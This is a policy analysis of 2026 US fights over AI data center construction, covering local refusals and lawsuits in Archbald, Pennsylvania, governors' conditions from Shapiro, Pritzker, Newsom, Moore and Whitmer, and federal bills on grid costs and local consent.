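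The Data Center Community Empowerment Act, introduced in the House on November 18, would address part of this problem by giving local governments access to independent technical experts, with support from the Department of Energy. Its House sponsors are the California Democrats Sam Liccardo and Scott Peters and the Republicans Nick Begich of Alaska and Erin Houchin of Indiana. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, had already introduced a Senate version.

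Liccardo argued that small towns facing the largest technology companies on their own will "get steamrolled" (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development*, 2026). With the expert advice the bill's sponsors describe, a county commissioner would not have to depend on a trip the developer paid for. The sponsors do not describe a new power to refuse data centers, which probably makes the bill easier for Republicans to support than Khanna's resolution.

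### Archbald's refusals

Archbald, a borough of 7,500 people near Scranton, faces more data center proposals than any other municipality in Pennsylvania. By the time Holsopple (2026) published *How tiny Archbald Borough is handling a data center rush*, developers had proposed seven campuses there. The first six would together have more than 50 buildings, each larger than a Walmart. The borough has twice refused a campus, and both refusals are now in court.

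In November 2025 the borough council created a zone for data centers. To build there, a developer has to show at public hearings that its plans meet the conditions in the zoning code. DeSmog's investigation *Data Centers Are Poised to Engulf a Pennsylvania Town* (2026) reports that developers had helped weaken those conditions.

The first refusal came in March 2026, when the council voted 5–0 to deny a permit for Project Scott, an 18-building data center campus on more than 400 acres beside a park. Under state law, the council had 45 days to continue its hearing, or the project would win approval automatically. A newspaper failed to print the legal notice for the next session, and the developer would not extend the deadline, so the council voted one day before it expired. The borough's lawyer wrote that the decision was "not based upon the merits" and served only to prevent automatic approval,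 according to WVIA News' *Archbald denies 18-building data center campus during special Friday afternoon meeting* (2026).

The developer blamed the borough for the missed hearing and accused the council of trying to reach a predetermined result. It then claimed that the project had won automatic approval on March 31 anyway (Audacy, *Developer claims "deemed approval" for Archbald data center*), and it appealed the denial in county court. The residents' group opposing the campuses has challenged the claim of automatic approval and the ordinance that created the zone. All three cases were active in early December, according to Stop Archbald Data Centers' *Legal Status* (2026). The group also reports that the developer refiled its plans for the land as a use that needs no public hearing.

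Stop Archbald Data Centers (2026) notes that the site is a quarter mile from a school and within 200 yards of homes. An automatic version of Khanna's buffer, set at a fixed distance, would have ruled it out without hearings, deadlines or newspaper notices. A simple rule also costs a small town less to defend than a judgment about dozens of zoning conditions.

The council refused a second time on October 21, voting 7–0 against Wildcat Ridge, a 14-building campus. The campus would have needed 1,600 MW of electricity and more than 3.3 million gallons of water a day in summer, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NEPA Town Kills 1.6 GW Wildcat Ridge Data Center Campus, 7-0 Vote* (2026). This time the council had finished its hearings. The developer, Cornell Realty, appealed to the county court on November 19, according to Bolus's *Data center developer appeals Archbald Borough Council's decision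 to deny zoning* (2026).

Cornell had earlier asked six of the seven council members to step aside, saying they were biased, as WVIA News reported in *Data center developer wants majority of Archbald council to recuse themselves* (2026). They declined. Many residents treated the hearings as a chance to say no, but the council's legal task was to decide whether the application met the zoning code. A member who had promised voters to stop data centers might look biased in making that decision.

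Developers in Pennsylvania also argue that a town cannot legally ban all data centers. One company planning an 11-building campus in Clifton and Covington townships said that data centers are a legitimate land use and that zoning with no place for them is unlawfully "exclusionary" (WVIA News, 2025). In August 2026, a county judge voided Clifton's data center ordinance after the company challenged it (WVIA News, 2026). The township's lawyer said the ordinance had in effect never become law, which suggests that the judge found a fault in how the township adopted it.

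If Congress gave towns a clear right to prohibit data centers, the exclusionary zoning argument would probably fail, so a binding version of Khanna's resolution would probably matter in Pennsylvania. However, landowners with sale agreements would lose money, and developers would probably turn to constitutional claims. In Monroe Township, New Jersey, a developer has already sued for $300 million on equal protection and free speech grounds after the township banned data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026).

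Lawsuits do not always intimidate towns. In Upper Merion, Pennsylvania, a developer's suit delayed a vote on a data center campus near King of Prussia, one of the places whose complaints had alarmed Khanna. A judge lifted the injunction on August 13, as 6abc reported in *Judge lifts injunction ahead of Upper Merion Board of Supervisors vote* (2026), and the Board of Supervisors then rejected the campus, according to WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia* (2026). Collingswood, New Jersey, began work on its own ban while the Monroe case was still in court.

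A less wealthy or less united town might settle. Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from northeastern Pennsylvania, argues that councils are forced to choose between approving projects their residents don't want and draining their budgets in court. In June he introduced a bill to stop developers from suing in federal court over refusals that rest on documented concerns. The bill would also bar federal agencies from issuing permits for a data center while its developer is challenging a local refusal in any court, according to his office's *Rep. Bresnahan introduces bill to give local municipalities power* (2026).

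The first protection would not help Archbald, where the developers sued in county court. The second could help, but only if a project needed a federal permit. The second would also penalize a developer for bringing a good case, such as one against a council that had ignored its own rules.

### The next town over

A town that refuses a data center may still end up next to one. Merrillville, Indiana, imposed a one-year moratorium while another project went up "right next door," according to Fortune (2026). Its council president said the town wanted to learn from that project's effects. If those effects are bad, Merrillville may get some of the noise and traffic from a project it had no vote on, and the tax revenue will go elsewhere.

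Neighboring councils can also reach opposite decisions. On November 17, four weeks after Archbald refused Wildcat Ridge, the council in nearby Olyphant voted 5–2 to settle with a different developer. The borough accepted a $101 million benefits agreement that left out the school district, as Bolus (2026) reported in *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents*. Nothing suggests that Archbald's refusal caused the settlement, but companies looking for a site can approach several towns and need only one to agree.

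For people who believe in local consent, this may be how the policy should work, because some towns would rather have the money and a project is better placed in one of them. The president of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce told WSB-TV that data centers are "a good fit" for some communities but not all. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican who promotes data centers, also thinks a community should be free to refuse one once it knows the terms. This defense depends on towns making informed choices, so the Empowerment Act and Khanna's impact reports matter even to people who want more construction.

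Electricity is harder to deal with locally. At full load all year, Wildcat Ridge would use as much power as about 1.3 million homes. Seven council members in a borough of 7,500 people decided whether to allow it, and other customers on the same grid had no vote. A town can keep out the generators and the trucks, but its residents may still pay for power lines and plants that serve a campus in another county. The power plants also need sites, and Holsopple reported that developers had proposed three in Dickson City, next to Archbald, to supply the industry.

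Khanna's text could allow a broader veto because it gives rights to every community "impacted" by a data center. If higher electricity bills count as an impact, hundreds of towns on a regional grid could each claim the right to block the same campus, and companies would build very little. His separate demand that household rates not rise is a more practical answer to the grid problem. Regulators could apply it across a utility's whole territory, including towns that had no say over the project.

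## The governors' approach: allow data centers that meet conditions

Most of the Democratic governors who may run in 2028 would let companies build data centers if the companies meet certain conditions. Andy Beshear of Kentucky has the simplest set of conditions. He told Axios in February 2026 that developers should pay for all of their power, pay their fair share of taxes and "be embraced by the community." Josh Shapiro, JB Pritzker and Gavin Newsom have since used executive orders or state law to press developers to meet similar demands.

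The case for conditions is that developers can fix most of what people dislike about data centers and can afford to do so. If a company pays for its own power plants and lines, its neighbors have less reason to fear higher bills. If it pays taxes, the public gets something in return. A state that bans the project gives up construction work and revenue to avoid harms the company could have prevented. Shapiro argued in August that these companies "can afford to be good neighbors" (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order*, 2026). Rob Bair, who leads the state's building trades council, said in the same announcement that Pennsylvania did not have to choose between construction jobs and protecting consumers.

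Conditions also allow data centers where few people live. Sam Robinson, a deputy chief of staff to Shapiro, told a state board that parts of Pennsylvania have "one house every square mile," and that nobody there would object. He is probably too optimistic, since residents worried about losing farmland have packed rural zoning meetings. But if Khanna's 2,500-foot buffer applied automatically, it would rule out about half the land at that density, even if no neighbors objected.

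### What a state can withhold

Governors mostly enforce conditions by withholding something a developer wants, such as a tax exemption or a quick permit. Pennsylvania's exemption spares data center developers the 6 percent sales tax on purchases for building and maintaining their campuses, according to *What Shapiro’s new data center order does — and doesn’t* (Meyer, 2026). A company that bought $1 billion of servers would save $60 million. Without the exemption, a company can still pay the tax and build in Pennsylvania, or it can go to a state that still offers a break.

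Permits give a governor more leverage because a company cannot legally build without them. But an agency generally has to judge applications by the standards in the law, so a governor usually cannot tell it to reject a project for creating too few jobs. A governor has more freedom to decide which applications the agency reviews first and how quickly it reviews them.

Utility rates can impose conditions on a data center for as long as it operates. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines for a developer that asked for 500 MW, but the campus draws only 200 MW. If the developer pays only in proportion to its use, it covers $40 million and other customers cover the rest. A minimum charge set at 80 percent of the requested power would make the developer cover $80 million. A governor who wants such rates has to persuade utility regulators or get a law passed.

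| Measure | What it relies on | What happens to a developer that refuses the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro's order, August 2026 | State permits and the sales tax exemption | Gets permits more slowly and no exemption |
| Pritzker's halt, June 2026 | The sales tax exemption | Gets no new state exemption, but neither does a developer that agrees |
| Newsom's laws, September 2026 | Utility rates, local approvals and environmental review | Has no right to opt out |
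| Moore's guidelines, February 2026 | The governor's support | Loses that support |
| Beshear's three conditions | The governor's support | No stated penalty |
| Van Hollen and Booker's bill, in committee | Connection to the grid | Waits behind other data centers, or may not connect |

### Shapiro's executive order

Shapiro spent 2025 recruiting data centers such as Amazon's, and his administration gave some large projects faster permits through a program called Fast Track. In his budget address on February 3, 2026, he said Pennsylvanians had "real concerns about these data centers ... and so do I." He announced a set of conditions, the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards, and published the details on May 27.

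The May version was voluntary. The state House passed legislation to write the standards into law, but the Republican-controlled Senate did not act on it, according to Columbia Gorge News (2026). Shapiro said this left him "no other option" but to act alone, and he signed an executive order on August 18.

To meet the GRID standards, a developer has to build, buy or bring online all the electric capacity its data center needs. At first, 10 percent of the energy must come from clean sources within the state, such as nuclear or hydroelectric plants. That share rises to 32 percent by 2035. Even then, a campus could get most of its power from gas. The developer must also hold public meetings, limit its water use, and sign agreements to fund local priorities such as schools.

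The economic requirements look easy for a large project to meet. The standards require $250 million in new investment, 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages, and 50 permanent jobs that pay at least 125 percent of the state's average wage. OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, would cost 80 times the minimum investment. The electricity requirement would probably be the expensive one for a developer to meet.

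**Permits.** *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) applies to data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. A developer can sign a consent order, an enforceable agreement with the state's Department of Environmental Protection to meet the GRID standards. The department then reviews the developer's permit applications as they come in and can issue each permit as soon as it is ready.

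A developer can refuse to sign this commitment and still apply. Shapiro's office explains this further down in the same announcement that says the department will review applications only from developers that have made the commitment. For a developer that refuses, the department will not start reviewing applications until the developer has every local approval and any water authorizations it needs. It will then issue no permits until it has reviewed all the developer's applications, so one late application could stop the company from even moving earth. Meyer reports that the administration thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would build this way.

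**Local approval.** Under the order, developers need local zoning approval to get a state permit, whether or not they sign the agreement. Previously, they could get state permits and break ground before a town had voted. David Sanko, who leads the state association of township supervisors, told Meyer that officials can feel pressured to approve a project once work has begun.

Columbia Gorge News described this as veto power for communities, which slightly overstates it. The order gives towns no new legal grounds for refusing a data center, and a developer can still sue to overturn a refusal, as two are doing in Archbald. The order also leaves open whether an automatic approval would count, such as the one Project Scott's developer claims to have won when the borough ran out of time.

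Official approval also does not prove that the community supports a project. Olyphant's council settled with a developer while residents pleaded with it not to. In Michigan, the Saline Township board first rejected rezoning for the OpenAI campus, then reversed itself to avoid a lawsuit, according to *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers* (Tamborrino, Marshall and colleagues, 2026). Shapiro's rule would treat such a reluctant approval the same as an enthusiastic one.

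New applicants for the sales tax exemption must now meet the GRID standards. Shapiro had asked the legislature to make this change, and when it did not, he told the Department of Revenue to rewrite its guidelines. This may be the part of the order most open to a legal challenge, because it relies on the department's power to prescribe "all necessary forms and procedures," and a developer could argue that a clean energy quota is neither. Shapiro said "Without question" when asked whether he had the authority to issue the order. If a court struck down one part, the rest of the order would stay in force.

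**Fast Track and secrecy.** The August order removes all data centers from Fast Track, even those that meet the GRID standards. Shapiro had earlier offered the program as a reward for meeting them. The order also bars state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers, but existing agreements remain in effect. Towns and counties can still sign them, so the order would not prevent the kind of local secrecy that Warnock complained about in Georgia.

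**Electricity costs.** Here the order mostly relies on persuasion. It directs Shapiro's special counsel for energy affordability to "advocate" for new rules before the state's Public Utility Commission. The rules would make data centers pay for their own grid connections. In an emergency, utilities would first cut power to data centers that had not secured new capacity for all of their demand. Data centers would also pay for a special auction that PJM, the regional grid operator, plans to hold to attract new power plants. If a data center went bankrupt, the utility could not pass that data center's share of the auction costs on to other customers.

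The commission may well agree, since its chairman, Steve DeFrank, welcomed the order and said "growth should pay for growth." The commission's decision matters most for developers that do not sign a consent order, because those that sign must pay the full cost of new power and lines regardless.

The order could affect most of the data centers proposed in Pennsylvania. Shapiro's office had seen reports of more than 100 proposals. The developers of 58 had contacted the environmental department, and only five projects had every permit for their first phase. Shapiro said most of the rest would never be built but were "scaring our communities" anyway. A developer without a customer or financing now has a harder time getting state permits to make its plan look real, because it needs a town's support first.

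But the state will not take back permits or tax exemptions it has already granted, and a later governor could rescind the order without asking the legislature.

### Pritzker's halt to tax breaks

Pritzker has put pressure on developers through the tax exemption he signed in 2019. By the end of 2024 the state had approved 27 projects, and the companies had invested $15.7 billion, nearly twice what they had projected, according to the University of Illinois. The exemptions were worth about $983 million, or roughly 6.25 percent of the qualifying investment.

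The projects supported an estimated 4,000 to 8,000 construction jobs, so Illinois gave up about $120,000 to $250,000 in tax per job. These figures overstate the cost if some companies would have built elsewhere without the exemption, because Illinois would have collected no sales tax from them. The figures also leave out permanent jobs.

In February 2026 Pritzker asked the legislature to suspend the tax breaks for two years, starting July 1. He also wanted lawmakers to raise data centers' electricity rates. A bill called the POWER Act would have made data centers supply and pay for their own renewable energy, report their water use and sign benefits agreements with the towns where they build. It stalled in the spring. Capitol News Illinois reported that the bill's supporters had complained of a "lack of engagement" from Pritzker. When it became clear the bill would not be ready, lawmakers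 from both chambers asked the governor to pause the tax breaks.

On June 5, Pritzker told Illinois's commerce department to stop processing new exemption agreements from July 1, according to Croke Fairchild's *Governor Pritzker Directs DCEO to Pause Data Center Investment Program Agreements* (2026). "Data centers are asking just too much for too little in return," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026).

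Pritzker's halt on tax breaks does not affect agreements that companies signed before July 1, and companies can still seek local tax relief, Roy (2026) reported. Axios' August summary therefore overstated the halt when it said he was revoking tax breaks. Pritzker also dropped the two-year limit he had proposed. The halt lasts until lawmakers impose tougher standards on data centers, according to Levy (2026) in *From Pennsylvania to Ohio to Texas, the governors’ races*.

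The decision angered some of Pritzker's union allies. The electrical workers' union, the IBEW, responded, "No governor is a king" (Miller 2026, *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements*). Climate Jobs Illinois, a coalition of unions, called the halt "shortsighted," arguing that it would not lower anyone's utility bill and would let other states take the investment and jobs (E&E News, *Pritzker hits pause on Illinois data center subsidies*).

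The unions are largely right about electricity bills, because a data center that pays sales tax on its servers still pays the same electricity rate. The tax would affect bills directly only if it persuaded companies not to build.

The better argument for the halt is that it gives companies a reason to want a deal. Before July, a developer lost nothing when the POWER Act stalled. Now it pays more tax on its equipment until the legislature acts. The national Moratorium Act would also hurt companies during a political deadlock, but much more severely, because they could not build at all.

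Unlike Shapiro's version, Pritzker's gives developers in Illinois no immediate financial reason to pay for their own power and win the town's support, because even those that do both get no exemption. Bloomberg Government reported that Pritzker planned to press lawmakers on electricity costs again during their veto session in mid-November.

### Newsom's seven laws

Newsom moved from caution to regulation in about a year. In 2025 he signed a law letting officials study whether data centers raise other customers' electricity prices, but vetoed a bill that would have made companies disclose their water use, Bisnow reported. He was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" before understanding how they would affect businesses and consumers, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Faces New Data Center Test as Backlash Builds*.

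On September 21, 2026, Newsom signed seven data center bills, including a water disclosure requirement much like the one he had vetoed. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) lists the bills.

| Law | Effect |
|---|---|
| SB 886, AB 2383 and SB 1168 | Regulators set rates that make data centers pay for grid connections and upgrades |
| AB 2469 | A local government cannot approve a data center until the developer discloses its projected water use |
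| AB 2619 | Operators report where their water comes from and how much they use |
| AB 1577 | Adds further reporting requirements |
| SB 887 | Data centers lose blanket exemptions from environmental review, though efficient ones can get a streamlined review |

Newsom said the laws would ensure that "those profiting from data centers aren't doing so at our expense," according to KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development*. Public opinion probably also changed his mind. In a July poll, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed building an AI data center in their community, and several cities had begun passing or considering moratoriums. Newsom had not answered Axios' survey in August, but by signing these bills he clearly supported conditions.

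Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that advises companies on energy projects, reports that Newsom had also helped negotiate two of the bills, SB 886 and AB 2383. Lawmakers announced a compromise on both on August 28 and passed them three days later, on the last day of the session.

Those two laws deal with the risk that a utility builds for a data center that never uses all the power it asked for. According to Pillsbury, companies should expect minimum payments, credit requirements and charges for leaving early. They will also have to disclose whether they have applied to connect the same data center elsewhere. Developers often make several applications for one project, and utilities that cannot spot the duplicates may plan for demand that never arrives.

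A data center with its own zero-emission power on site can reduce what it owes for new generation, but only by the amount that power covers, so installing a few solar panels would not eliminate the charge.

The water law requires a developer to disclose its plans and pay the full cost of any new pipes, treatment or storage for the facility, according to LAist. But it doesn't limit how much water the data center can use. A town that finds the planned amount too high has to refuse the project itself.

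California's approach is more durable than Shapiro's or Pritzker's because a future governor cannot repeal a law by executive order. The rate laws also cover data centers that don't want state help. Their effect depends on the California Public Utilities Commission, which must decide how large a data center has to be to qualify and how to calculate the charges. The commission does not set rates for city-owned utilities, whose customers depend on local officials for similar protection. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the commission will do most of this work under his successor.

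The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the bills, arguing that more regulation could make California less attractive to developers. SB 886 still passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 49 to 7, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of its sponsors.

### Governors who rely on persuasion

Wes Moore of Maryland, who made data centers easier to build in 2024, has changed his position about as much as Shapiro has. But his February 2026 guidelines are weaker than Shapiro's order because they only set out what a project must do to win his support.

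A governor's support can help a company deal with state agencies and reassure local officials. But a developer that already has land, zoning and a grid connection may not need it. Shapiro's standards were also voluntary in May. Less than three months later, he made them conditions for faster permits and tax breaks, presumably because he did not expect goodwill to be enough to get developers to meet them.

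Moore's earlier veto of a bill to study data centers is also awkward for him now. A state that wants to set conditions needs to know how data centers affect its grid, water and budget, which the study was meant to examine.

Beshear's list has a similar problem because two of its three conditions are vague. A "fair share" of taxes could mean no exemption or just a smaller one. A council vote, a referendum or simply the absence of protest might count as a community embracing a project. The August order at least gives Shapiro's version a definite test, local zoning approval, though officials can grant it without most residents' support.

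Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey has begun to turn a campaign promise into policy. Her plan, released in May 2026, would require data center owners to supply their own power and pay for grid upgrades. She also told state agencies to develop guidelines on noise, light and pollution. Tamborrino and colleagues reported that dozens of New Jersey towns had already banned data centers by June, which suggests that many residents wanted something stricter than guidelines.

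### The Van Hollen-Booker bill

Electric grids cross state lines, which limits what any governor can do about power costs. Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey, both possible 2028 candidates, want federal regulators to address part of the problem. Van Hollen introduced the *Power for the People Act of 2026* with Booker and six other Democratic senators as cosponsors.

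The bill covers data centers that need more than 50 MW, twice the threshold in Shapiro's order. It would have the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, make grid operators put new data centers in a separate "load queue" for connection. Once the rule took effect, no new data center could connect without going through that queue.

To get priority in the queue, a data center would have to meet all of these conditions:

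- Its owner pays for enough new low- or zero-carbon power to serve it for as long as it operates, including at times of peak demand. Batteries or an agreement to cut its power use can cover part of this.
- It has low- or zero-carbon backup power, which rules out diesel generators.
- Construction workers earn prevailing wages, and contractors use registered apprentices.
- The operator of any new power plant agrees to stay neutral if its workers want to unionize.

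Among data centers that qualified, those with the lowest carbon emissions for the power they used would get higher priority.

Grid operators could also delay or refuse to connect a data center that was likely to make power less reliable or less affordable for other customers. This could be the strictest part of the bill. Where power plants are scarce, almost any large data center would push up prices in the capacity market, the auction that pays plants to be available when demand peaks. Shapiro's order cites an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that data centers account for 46 percent of the cost of the last four auctions. A cautious grid operator might therefore refuse new data centers for years, which would amount to a regional moratorium, while one that wanted more business might let most of them connect.

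The bill would also make each data center pay for local transmission upgrades that the grid would not otherwise need, on top of its normal share of the cost of the existing grid.

But the bill is much weaker on the retail rates that states control. It would only require each state with an existing or proposed data center to "consider" a separate rate class, with minimum charges, longer contracts and larger deposits. A state commission could hold a hearing and decide against it. So even if the bill creates a strict national queue for data centers, customers in some states could still pay for power plants built to serve those centers.

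Booker argues that the United States can lead in AI only if the costs do not fall on "working families in places like New Jersey," according to Senator Chris Van Hollen's office. Representatives Kweisi Mfume of Maryland and Paul Tonko of New York introduced a House version of the Power for the People Act on April 9, 2026, according to Mfume's office (*Reps. Mfume, Tonko Introduce Power for the People Act*, 2026).

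Like the Moratorium Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. A new version might have a better chance if the sponsors kept only the rules on costs, since Trump has said he would have signed a Republican bill to make technology companies pay for their own power infrastructure. Republicans would probably be less willing to accept the union and carbon conditions.

### Too hostile to business, or too weak?

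Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, had considered Shapiro the leader of the "Abundance Democrats," who want government to make it easier to build. He called the August order "just more of the old business-bashing Dem playbook," as quoted in Axios' *The stakes of Josh Shapiro's data center pivot*.

When Shapiro signed the order, he called those "recklessly" pushing data centers "greedy" and "predatory," according to The Express' *Gov. Shapiro signs data center executive order. Critics say it falls short* (2026). But the order still gives companies a way to build, and Pennsylvania's construction unions support the standards behind it. Thierer's criticism therefore applies more to what Shapiro said than to the policy itself.

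Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition has made a more specific objection. Tamborrino and colleagues reported that he warned states against treating data centers differently from other large industrial projects. A steel mill can also use a lot of power and water, so it is fair to ask why only data centers need a consent order. The best defense of the tax conditions is that data centers get a special exemption, so a state can reasonably ask for something in return. On electricity, Van Hollen and Booker argue in their bill that data centers as a group are adding enough demand to overwhelm the grid. Neither point explains why a data center should have to hire a minimum number of people before it can get a permit quickly.

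Supporters of a moratorium object that governors are still helping an industry that voters want them to stop. Will Lawrence, who has since won a House seat in Michigan, said in June that Democrats were "shooting themselves in the foot politically" on data centers. He wanted a 12-month halt to new construction. Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, also wanted a pause and said he had "lit the fuse" on the fights in Pennsylvania towns. Khanna called for a pause in Pennsylvania too.

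Environmental groups disagreed about how far the state should go. The League of Conservation Voters praised Shapiro's order. The Natural Resources Defense Council called it "a strong start" but said there was more to do. Food & Water Watch and hundreds of other groups want a national halt.

One weakness of conditions is that regulators apply them mostly project by project. Developers have proposed at least six campuses in Archbald alone. Even if every campus met the GRID standards, together they could still transform the town. Shapiro's order doesn't limit how many can go ahead, so the borough would have to do that through its zoning, which developers are already challenging in court.

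Conditions on power, taxes and local approval also don't restrict what companies do with the computers. A developer could meet the conditions set by Beshear, Shapiro and Newsom and still use the data center to train an AI system that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez consider dangerous. Governors worried mainly about bills and land regard that as a separate problem for Congress, but it is the main reason the Moratorium Act's sponsors want to stop construction.

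## Democrats who favor building, and those who would regulate AI itself

Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, also puts conditions on data centers, but she has argued for building them more openly than most of the 2028 field. Rahm Emanuel wants construction to continue too, and thinks supplying enough power is the harder problem. Pete Buttigieg and Chris Murphy have focused on the AI models that companies train and run in data centers.

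### Whitmer's case for the Saline Township campus

Whitmer made her fullest argument for data centers in December 2025, while state utility regulators were considering power contracts for the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Saline Township. "The question isn't whether they will be built," she wrote in a comment that the Michigan Governor's Office published as *Gov. Whitmer Submits Public Comment in Support of Stargate Project* (2025). She argued that Michigan could either take the jobs and enforce its own environmental laws or lose the projects to states "with far less oversight." She added that China was building quickly to get ahead of America. Josh Shapiro had made a similar appeal that September, promising that "together, we will defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy," Axios reported.

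The claim that companies will build somewhere anyway is strong when one governor makes it. If Michigan turns down a campus, the company can go to Ohio, and the country has just as many data centers. The claim weakens as more states refuse, and 12 of the 34 winners in the governors' races called by early November 2026 supported bans or moratoriums, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). It also fails against Ocasio-Cortez's bill, which would stop construction in every state at once. To oppose a national halt, Whitmer would have to rely on her point about China.

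The promised benefits are large for a rural township. Whitmer expected 1,500 jobs elsewhere in the county, in addition to the construction and permanent jobs she had already announced. The developer, Related Digital, agreed to put $14 million into fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. In June 2026 the companies added $10 million for a local recreation center, including a pool with a lazy river.

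Tax revenue is the biggest item. Oracle (2026) projects an average of more than $150 million a year for nearly two decades, with almost half going to Saline Township. The township's share comes to about $500,000 per resident over the lease, though it would go to the township's budget, not to residents. Even a tenth of that would be a lot for a township that had been taxing farmland.

The campus will cost $16 billion but have only 450 permanent jobs on site, or about $36 million per job. Bridge Michigan noted that when General Motors announced a $7 billion investment in two Michigan factories in 2022, it promised 4,000 jobs, or less than $2 million per job. To attract data centers, Whitmer had also signed tax breaks for their developers in early 2025, as Tomich (2025) reported in *Tax breaks, power lines help Michigan lure Stargate*.

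Democrats in the state disagreed about who would pay for the campus's 1,400 MW of power. Whitmer's office said the project needed no new generation. Attorney General Dana Nessel expected it to need at least $500 million in power plants, batteries and other structures, and asked how anyone knew that customers of the utility, DTE, would not be "left holding the bag," according to Michigan Public (2025). Joey Andrews, a Democratic state representative who cosponsored Michigan's data center laws, thought the project would help keep other customers' rates down. The law bars utilities from shifting a data center's costs onto other customers.

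The state commission approved the contracts that December. They run for about 19 years, long enough for DTE to recover much of what it spends if the customer stays and pays its bills. Earthjustice's *Michigan's Public Service Commission Grapples with AI Data Center Load* reports that the environmental law group appealed in April 2026, objecting to the commission's use of an expedited approval called "ex parte."

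### Resistance in Saline Township

In September 2025, the township board voted against rezoning the project's 575-acre site. Related Digital and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, a charge developers have also made against towns in Pennsylvania. The board settled in October, and Whitmer announced the project about a week later.

Jennifer Zink, then the township's treasurer, doubted that continuing the fight would have worked. "I think a judge would've favored it because Gretchen Whitmer wants it here," she said in a story carried by ArcaMax. Zink may have overestimated the governor's influence, since a judge would have had to decide the case on zoning law. But local officials are more likely to settle if they believe the state has already decided. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that Zink resigned in May 2026, citing death threats.

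More than 100 people protested in Saline, chanting "No Secret Deals." E&E News' *A 'sleeping giant' in Michigan politics* described the project's backers, Whitmer and the Trump White House, as a "rare alliance."

The criticism grew after June 1, 2026, when Whitmer attended the groundbreaking and posed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Detroit Democrat, called Whitmer's support for the project "disgusting." Will Lawrence, then running for the House, called Whitmer's appearance "a slap in the face" to residents who had said they didn't want the project.

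At the ceremony, Altman suggested that the site might be where "cancer gets cured." Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, was more cautious. He said nobody had built on this scale before and "we learn as we go," according to Michigan Public's *Company leaders optimistic "responsible development" of Saline data center will set example* (2026). Residents had worried about the companies learning as they built, because some of the damage from a mistake might be permanent. The first part of the campus should open in early 2027.

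### Whitmer's pledge for companies

Whitmer said in June that she would not sign a moratorium. In July she asked the legislature to turn the utility commission's existing protections into law, including minimum bills, collateral and fees for leaving early, and she asked companies to sign a voluntary ten-point pledge (Michigan Governor's Office, *Gov. Whitmer Launches Michigan Affordable and Responsible Growth Action Plan*, 2026).

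In the strongest points of the pledge, companies promise to pay for the generation and grid upgrades their data centers need, and to pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether they use it or not. Other points add little. Companies promise to follow environmental law, to report what regulators already require, and to "affirm and support" a favorable finding by Michigan regulators that large customers can lower everyone else's costs.

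Five named companies signed within a day: Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Verrus. The Michigan Governor's Office's announcement, *Gov. Whitmer Secures Six Company Commitments to Michigan Affordability and Responsible Growth* (2026), refers to six in its headline. The speed suggests that the terms required little of these companies beyond what they already owed or had promised elsewhere. The terms still have some value, since Michigan already enforces several of them.

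Tim Minotas of the Michigan Sierra Club said, "Pledges and promises are not enough," and asked for a moratorium until lawmakers passed enforceable rules. Legislators in both chambers had proposed one lasting until April 1, 2027, according to Michigan Advance's *Whitmer rolls out data center plan, calls on lawmakers to pass laws* (2026). Whitmer leaves office in January, so her refusal to sign a moratorium will not bind the next governor.

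The pledge also contains no promise to leave if a community objects. Whitmer has since moved closer to that idea, saying on October 29 that a data center proposed for Delhi Township would have to win residents' support, as Roth (2026) reported in *Whitmer says Delhi Township data center project will have to win local support*. If she had applied that test in Saline Township when the board voted no, the project probably would not have passed.

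Her support for data centers may have hurt her chances in 2028. Bill Ballenger, a political analyst and former Republican lawmaker, told Planet Detroit that the backlash and her appearances with Trump had probably ended any presidential hopes. Whitmer said in May that she would not run, then said "Never say never" a few hours later. She remained popular in Michigan, so Ballenger's view seems to be a guess about Democratic primary voters in other states.

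### The unions and the pro-growth Democrats

Building trades unions agree with Whitmer that data centers are coming, and want their members to build them. Brent Booker, president of the Laborers' International Union of North America, told Axios that the country should plan for data centers "constructed with union labor" and expand the energy supply for the communities they affect. The energy condition is close to what many opponents want, though Booker would meet it by building more.

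In Saline Township, for example, unions got a project labor agreement with the companies that covers 14 skilled trades. Such an agreement sets the terms of work for a whole project before any workers are hired. By June more than 700 union members were working there. Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, said in Oracle's announcement that the country's ability to lead in AI depends partly on "America's ability to build."

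Most of these workers' jobs end when the data center is finished, so the trades need a steady supply of new projects. A one-year pause therefore hurts them more than it would hurt a union whose members have permanent jobs, which probably explains why the trades object so strongly even to temporary halts.

Other unions see AI mainly as a threat to their members' jobs. The Teamsters want a human operator in every self-driving truck, and Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania has backed them. A hopeful could consistently support both the Teamsters on trucks and the Laborers on data centers, because the Teamsters' demand would limit how companies use AI, while the Laborers' demand concerns who does the construction.

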